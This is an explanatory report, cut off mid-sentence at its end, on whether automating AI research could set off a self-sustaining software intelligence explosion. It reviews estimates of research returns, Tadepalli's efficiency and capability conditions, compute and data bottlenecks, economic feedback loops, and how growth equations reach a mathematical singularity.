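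Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. If companies did slow down, a missed date in 2027 would be poor evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak.

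## Whether research returns are high enough to sustain the loop

Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. A company with such AI would suddenly have a far larger research staff, so progress would probably jump. Progress would then keep accelerating on the same chips only if the staff grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

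### The standard model

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and others used the same approach to study particular fields, including computer chips, agriculture and medicine. For AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are already doing. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

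growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the software's percentage rate of improvement halves by the time it is 4 times as efficient. To keep the old pace, the company would need about 3.2 times as many researchers (4^(0.5/0.6)).

As Tadepalli notes, AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

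A company with a fixed human staff must therefore slow down in this model. Automation changes that, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all of the research, and C is the fixed amount of compute that runs it, then:

L = C × A

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on the exponent λ − β. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the return to research effort, r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

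The following table compares two cases. Both assume that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from having twice as many AI researchers | 1.52-fold | 1.52-fold |
| Increase in the difficulty of the next doubling | 1.41-fold | 1.68-fold |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
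| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |

An r of 1.2 makes progress accelerate by itself, but slowly. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take almost four years, compared with five years at a steady six months each. By then, software would be improving only twice as fast as at the start.

### Estimates of r

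Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that efficiency eventually settles into steady growth too, with:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. It seems to be low for the US economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Bloom's data to calculate that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of about 0.27.

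For computer hardware, Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for the returns to research, though they suspect these are somewhat too high. These returns didn't lead to runaway progress in chips, because the threshold of 1 matters only when a technology does the research that improves it.

Most estimates for software are between these extremes.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
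|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
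| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware still growing | None | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware fixed | None | 0.5 to 2 |

The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the other ranges from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but two of these intervals include values both above and below 1.

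The chess estimate has the best data behind it. Regular measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, go back to 2013, and Erdil and colleagues converted these into gains in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they instead fitted the full equation to 255 data points, they got an r of 0.83.

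The simple method can fail because it assumes that growth rates are already steady. If a research team stays the same size for ten years, its software will still improve for a while, at a falling rate, and dividing that improvement by zero growth in effort would give an infinite return. In chess, this kind of mismatch was enough to make returns that were too low to sustain the loop appear high enough.

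Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of the other four fields. They combined it with the number of people publishing papers in the field and with prior assumptions about λ and β. With so little data, those assumptions strongly influence the results.

Eth and Davidson's ranges are informed guesses. They started from evidence such as the 1.4 for computer vision, then allowed for up to twice as much progress from post-training and faster-running models, and up to twice as much again from new capabilities. This gave a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because software research may depend on a growing supply of compute.

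### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The largest problem is deciding what counts as research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) bases its figure of 1.9 for language models on the number of published papers about language processing. But the transformer uses residual connections, a technique inspired mainly by work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, while counting every vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language models.

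Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the staff and compute of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while software for language models became about 3 times as efficient each year. If only staff count as research effort, r is about 1.3:

ln 3/ln 2.3 ≈ 1.3

If compute counts for two-thirds of the effort, as its share of research spending suggests, r drops to just under 1. Neither figure includes outside researchers whose ideas OpenAI used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

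Software efficiency is hard to measure too. Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, but a company needs inference efficiency to run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at the same rate. Better training can also produce smarter AI researchers rather than more of them. Using the standard model then requires assuming that a smarter AI is worth a fixed number of ordinary ones.

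Estimates of r are biased in both directions. Some past software gains depended on scale, so r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r. The equation may also be wrong for an intelligence explosion, since economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while an automated research staff might grow a hundredfold.

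In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so nearly in step that Erdil and colleagues compare the 67 years of figures to about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. There are good reasons to believe that research affects productivity, but this dataset can't show how much.

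Even a correct estimate of r wouldn't settle the question permanently, because r will change. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. They see no reason to think the first AI that can do all AI research will be close to those limits, so r could stay above 1 for a long time after automation. They also argue that an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon, while more improvements are left to find.

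### How fast an explosion would be

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, after about a year and a half software is improving 10 times as fast as at the start.

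A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With a λ of 0.6 and the same ratio r of about 1.4, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of one and a half. Both calculations assume that r stays constant and that nothing else holds research back. They also start from today's pace, so they leave out any initial jump from adding millions of new researchers.

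### An explosion of efficiency

Toby Ord argues that this model describes an "efficiency explosion", because A measures how efficiently AI can do research. In the model, a company runs more and more copies of an AI that never gets smarter. An intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes better at thinking, is much harder to model because nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a suitable scale.

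Ord suggests treating the model as a kind of lower bound. An AI research staff could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably choose whichever mix worked best. So if efficiency gains alone are enough for an explosion, adding gains in intelligence shouldn't prevent one.

This reasoning holds only if AI can already do all of the research.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

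Tadepalli models the period in which people still do some of the research. In this model, capability means the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency means how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

How much the remaining human tasks hold research back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. σ is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs, such as writing code and designing experiments, when their relative price changes by 1%.

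| σ | How much more code the company uses, relative to experiment design | Change in relative spending on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more | Falls by half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls by about 30% |
| 1 | Twice as much | Stays the same |
| 2 | 4 times as much | Doubles |

When σ is 0, the company needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, a task takes up a smaller share of the budget as it gets cheaper, and the cost of research depends increasingly on the tasks that haven't become cheaper. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1 for research tasks.

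Efficiency alone can't then sustain an explosion. If L people work at the company and AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research can never exceed:

L × (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, a σ of 0.5 and an AI that can do half of the tasks. Even with unlimited free work from the AI, the company could get no more done than 400 people working without AI. Moving all its staff to the other half of the tasks would double its output, and using much more AI work where it could partly replace theirs would double it again. Making the AI cheaper could not raise this limit, but an AI that could do 90% of the tasks would raise it to the equivalent of 10,000 people.

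Better capability alone can't sustain the loop either, because it doesn't keep enlarging the research workforce. Suppose the company's chips can run enough AI to do the work of 300 people. If the AI learns every remaining task, the company has the equivalent of at most 400 researchers, counting its human staff, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Once this workforce stops growing, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. The company needs better efficiency to enlarge the workforce, much as an economy needs population growth to get more workers.

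Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. In the long run, the lower of these two returns, η and μ, determines whether progress accelerates, so a very high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

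In this model, AI never quite learns every task. An explosion is still possible if efficiency improves fast enough, because the share of tasks left to humans can shrink quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling. If AI did learn every task, the capability condition would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in the standard model.

### Efficiency is close to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing growth rates. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, that gives:

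efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of using open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates get a sixth each. They are the historical gains in training language models, the gains in computer vision, and the small part of the language-model gains that didn't depend on scale. Other reasonable choices would change the result a lot.

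| Choice of data | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| Use only the fall in inference prices | 1.4 |
| Use only the gains that didn't depend on scale | 0.1 |
| Count experimental compute as part of research effort | 0.8 |
| Use staff growth across the whole sector, about 23% a year | About 4 |

The calculation also relies on the simple method that overstated the return in chess threefold. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues found that the simple and full methods nearly agreed, so the error here may be much smaller. But with an estimate of 1.07, even a small error could change the conclusion. The growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, the inference prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other estimates mostly describe the decade before.

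The estimate could also be too low. Tadepalli's efficiency measures track the price at which AI reaches a fixed score. An AI that chose experiments better than the best human researchers would count as more efficient in the model, but the price of answering science questions wouldn't show that gain.

### Capability has more room to spare

Measuring capability is harder because nobody has published a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli sorts tasks by how long they take people and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. If we know how working hours are divided between short and long tasks, we can convert a longer time horizon into a larger share of automated work.

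Tadepalli estimates this division from METR's tasks. Among tasks of over four hours, the share of working hours taken up by tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that is left:

1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.6

Time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, but larger training runs produced part of that growth. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, the part that would continue if compute stopped growing. With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold. The shorter doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November would raise the returns to about 4.1 if the other figures stayed the same.

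This estimate is uncertain, partly because the exponent of 1.31 depends on just 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR also designed or selected its tasks for testing AI, so their lengths may not reflect how researchers spend their time. Including tasks of over one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. A σ of 0 would have a similar effect. Both changes together would reduce the returns to about 0.5.

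### Why 49% isn't the chance of an explosion

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from a range for each input and counted how often each condition held.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
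| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion. The result depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and nobody knows how likely each value in them is. For example, leaving out the very low estimate based on gains that didn't depend on scale would raise the typical efficiency returns to about 1.26, and the efficiency condition would then hold in roughly 70% of draws instead of 56%. The draws also can't account for errors in the model itself, which leaves out experimental compute and assumes that, within each task, more AI work can fully substitute for better work.

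The efficiency condition was usually harder to meet, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

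### What this means for efficiency pressure

If Tadepalli is right, the search for efficiency helps make a self-improvement loop possible. A 20% saving, like the one OpenAI made in serving GPT-5.6, would let a company run 25% more AI researchers on the chips it already uses for research. A company could therefore strengthen the loop even if it only wanted to lower its costs.

But strong pressure to economise doesn't by itself raise r. If competition leads companies to hire more researchers, efficiency will improve faster, but r measures that improvement relative to the added effort. A 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain is barely enough to sustain the loop if research staff must grow 2.4-fold a year to produce it. If the same gain took only 23% more staff each year, an explosion would be much more likely once AI could do the research.

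We therefore can't tell from falling prices whether the loop would sustain itself unless we also know how much research went into lowering them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of their research. They say better estimates of r would need data on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

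## Whether computing power and data would hold the loop back

A company that automated its whole research staff could still run short of compute or data. Researchers need compute to test ideas and train the resulting models, and the models need data to learn from. Tadepalli's two conditions don't cover shortages of experimental or training compute, so either shortage could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

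### Why experiments could be a bottleneck

AI researchers can rarely work out on paper whether an idea will help, so they have to train a model to find out. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small models but not in large ones. If a company added ten million AI researchers but no chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

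Better researchers would get more out of each experiment, but that gain would stop growing once the experiments were as good as they could be. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each further improvement would take more experiments than the last.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on this objection, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research labour, L, and experimental compute, K, both start at 1 and have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, then:

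research output = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

With K fixed at 1, doubling the labour raises output by a third. Ten times as much labour raises it 1.82-fold, and 100 times as much, 1.98-fold. With unlimited labour, 1/L falls to zero and output is 2, so even trillions of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the speed of research.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and σ below 1, unlimited labour multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

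| σ | Largest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | About 30-fold |
| 0.87 | About 100-fold |
| 0.91 | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 | No limit |

Most estimates for other industries lie between about 0.45 and 0.87. An estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to about fivefold.

The loop could also stop sustaining itself long before research reached its ceiling. With σ at 0.83, a 1% increase in labour speeds up research by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.2% once the company has 1,000 times as much labour. Each software improvement would still enlarge the AI workforce, but that growth would contribute less and less to the next improvement.

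### What four companies' choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute and labour can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation:

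log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage/price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages makes a company use about 6 times as much compute per employee. A σ this far above 1 means compute would not be a hard bottleneck.

But the largest models were growing too, and experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

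The same behaviour can support both results. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages, and a company starts using 6 times as much research compute per employee while its largest training runs also become 6 times as large. If we count compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price. If we count large experiments, it runs the same number per employee as before even though each one costs 3 times as much, as if it had no alternative.

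Whitfill and Wu can't tell which version is right, and their data are weak. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates of σ wouldn't change if the true ratio was different but constant, but the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The estimate based on compute also fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. The other estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

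If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r, the return to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software advanced. A fixed human staff could then set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is exactly 1, compute matters in proportion to its weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, which divides the effective return to research by about three, bringing it below 1.

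The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they do, the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion, but that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also considers it crucial whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. Some important improvements might have failed a test on a small model. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

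### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson argues that σ should be higher in AI research than in a factory. The factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase labour by many factors of ten. Those estimates also mostly measure changes within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and σ tends to be closer to 1. AI researchers might reorganise a company's research in days or weeks.

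The factory estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers estimated how the speed of progress would change if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast. If σ were 0.5, no improvement in labour could achieve that.

Another reply is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because the company will use the better software in those runs too.

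Davidson answers that if large experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should already have slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the world's chips could carry out fewer of the largest training runs each year, yet software kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. But if much of the measured progress came from using old inventions in larger runs, it could have continued even if researchers were inventing less.

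Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10-fold implausible and has some doubts about one below 30-fold. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the training code. They could also work on things that need few large experiments, such as the tools a model uses. Limited compute would stop an explosion only if it ruled out all of these approaches.

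The *TasteVal* results are some evidence that AI can get more out of each experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like the one Claude Opus 5.5 showed on *TasteVal* wouldn't remove the bottleneck. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the same chips would support more and more research.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labour could probably learn much more from the same amount of compute.

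Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, he thinks compute would make little difference early in an explosion, but the formula gives a noticeable difference fairly soon.

| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if σ is 1 | Speed-up if σ is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 100,000-fold | 316-fold | 20-fold |

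AI companies could test this directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each team achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, AI systems that do research would still be valuable, mainly for getting more out of each experiment. The company would be using them to respond to efficiency pressure. Progress would speed up for a while, but its long-run pace would depend on how fast the company could add chips.

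### Why training runs might have to keep growing

A company also needs compute to train the model it will use. Many of the largest software gains so far depended on scale, so if training runs stopped growing, AI researchers might invent excellent algorithms that were of little use until the company had more chips.

Ho points out that existing models of a software intelligence explosion don't count larger training runs as a source of software progress. They overestimate r because they treat gains that partly came from buying chips as the result of research. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if software improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, which could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. For example, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to 0.95.

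But Ho's faster rate of software progress raises r from 1 to about 2.1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Halving that gives about 1.05, so the two corrections nearly cancel and r is almost exactly at the threshold.

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that software progress depends only on experimental compute, not on labour. They chose this assumption partly to keep their model simple. If it is right, halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of software efficiency, and hiring more AI researchers wouldn't help.

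Ho considers the evidence for a training bottleneck suggestive but not decisive. It comes mainly from a study of very small models by Gundlach and colleagues. Even when extrapolated, the study's results could explain an improvement of only 2.23-fold a year, far below Ho's figure of 10-fold. Ho also cites a reinforcement learning study in which better algorithms changed how steeply results improved with compute, so scale dependence may not be limited to the methods Gundlach and colleagues studied.

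However, better data might continue to help even if the number of chips stayed fixed. AI researchers might also find new methods that save a lot of compute at today's scale. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. The lack of discoveries so far is weaker evidence of this if companies mostly looked for methods that suited their growing training runs.

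Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, but still gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson, who is more sceptical of these bottlenecks, gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least that much in under a year without more hardware. Although they disagree about the bottlenecks, Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range.

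### The case that data will run short

AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a new skill. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes why this might slow the loop.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that much of the data AI needs doesn't exist, in which case learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help. AI research involves skills that people learn from experience and rarely write down, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running an enormous computing cluster. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He expects that a company would need months of these recordings to begin, that its first attempt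 to use them would fail, and that many such delays would add several years to an intelligence explosion.

Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning and sells them to leading AI companies. To make tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, it needs people who are very good at attacking models, and the number it can hire is limited. McIntyre says companies that try to produce these tasks too quickly will "just produce slop".

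AI can produce some of its own training data, especially when a computer can check the results. For instance, a model can write thousands of mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. This is harder for messier work, because a model that doesn't understand a job can't write realistic examples of it, and it may never learn the job without them.

### Why data might slow the loop without stopping it

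In its 2026 reply, Forethought argues that if software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, an explosion driven by software doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

The more ambitious part of the reply is that AI researchers could invent a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do. A learning method can work across many areas even though, as critics point out, trained models often do badly outside the areas they were trained in. For example, the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can master either chess or Go, although a model trained only on chess can't play Go. A better method developed on code and mathematics might therefore work for many other jobs. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, it would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

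Human brains show that such efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would quickly find a way to achieve it. Forethought acknowledges that it's unclear how much more efficiently language models have come to learn. Some companies may also refuse to share their data because it could help their competitors, although Forethought expects most to make deals eventually.

Forethought identifies two ways data would slow an explosion. The first concerns the quality of the data. Developers have improved their data largely by selecting or buying the best human work, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to produce better examples itself, which takes thinking time and compute. This should be possible where setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is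 easier than solving it.

Forethought calls the other the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, it might have only a few papers to learn from, and could be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer. It could generate more training material, but that would take resources.

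Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. For example, if each doubling of software efficiency would normally take 10% less time than the last, it would still take about 10% less time after every doubling had been slowed by the same proportion.

| Doubling | No data problems | Every doubling takes 50% longer | Extra delay grows with each doubling |
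|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.4 months | 8.1 months | 6.2 months |
| Third | 4.9 months | 7.3 months | 6.4 months |

A constant delay postpones the gains, but each doubling is still shorter than the last. In the final column, data problems multiply the time needed by a further 1.15 at each doubling, and progress slows. Forethought expects the delay to stay roughly constant because little has been written about any new method when it first appears. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it, and the delay could grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

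Reed and Forethought agree more about the period before an explosion. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are far fewer examples of good research judgement than of good code. The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI is already overcoming this shortage, at least on a small set of research tasks.

### Whether money would relieve the shortages

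Better AI earns companies more money, which they can spend on chips and on paying experts for data. This creates an economic feedback loop, because the added compute improves AI further. The definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes this loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological ones. For example, better AI software can help researchers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. This could happen even if each loop were too weak to sustain itself alone.

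Their article for a general audience, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the condition more simply. Growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. That return depends on labour's current share of the economy, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI can do in each sector.

In the simplest model, AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to reach the threshold. Automating a task in chip research contributes about 10 times as much towards it as automating one in ordinary goods production, because returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

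These thresholds are low partly because the simplest model sets σ at 1, so the tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. With a lower σ, each additional AI worker would add less, and AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly for growth to stay explosive. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to accelerate to the extreme growth in the model.

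The economic loop can also work within one company, where Cunningham and colleagues say it is clearly already operating. By their rough figures, the software loop has a strength of 0.56, and it needs 1 to sustain itself. Let y be the proportion by which one extra ECI point raises a company's budget for compute. If compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, and we ignore spending on data, their condition becomes:

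0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1

The 6.5y comes from larger training runs, and the 4.3y from more compute for experiments and AI researchers. To sustain acceleration, the company would need y to be at least 4%. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the index has risen by about 16 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, and compute budgets rose in line with revenue, y would be (ln 3)/16, or about 7%. Revenue could therefore pay for enough compute to sustain acceleration, even if the loop is too weak to do so by itself.

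This calculation is probably too optimistic. Some of the revenue growth came from customers discovering what existing models could do, and the 0.56 relies on Anthropic staff's high estimate of their own productivity. AI companies still pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue from current models. Above all, the calculation assumes that a company can spend more without driving up the price of chips.

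### Chips, power and capital

One company can usually get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the whole industry can't. If every AI company tries to double its compute at once, much of the extra money goes into higher prices until factories can produce more. Training compute has also recently grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This can continue for some time if a few companies devote a rising share of those chips to their largest runs, but it can't continue indefinitely because the share can't exceed 100%.

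AI could eventually help increase the supply of computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops that Forethought considers most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest, because they depend on factories.

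New chips need data centres, which need land, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies have cancelled $85 billion of American data-centre projects in the last three years. AI can speed up the design of a data centre but may do little to persuade nearby residents to accept it.

Capital could become the tightest limit if each improvement keeps requiring a much larger investment. A company that spends $50 billion a year on compute and triples its spending every year would be spending about $36 trillion a year after six years, more than the United States currently produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI also made the economy grow much faster. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at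 their companies over the previous three years.

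## Whether growth could approach a mathematical singularity

In one simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the economy reached a mathematical singularity within six years. Equations can easily reach infinity by a definite date, but this does not show whether real AI progress could follow them, or for how long.

### How an equation reaches infinity

The four quantities in this table all start at 1 and at first grow equally fast. They differ in how much their growth speeds up as they get larger.

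| Years | Linear: dA/dt = 1 | Exponential: dA/dt = A | Doubly exponential: dA/dt = A(1 + ln A) | Hyperbolic: dA/dt = A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 33 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 295 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 595 | Infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 194 million | No value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. Hyperbolic growth is behind doubly exponential growth for most of the first two years but then reaches infinity, which doubly exponential growth never does.

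Most singularity models come down to this equation:

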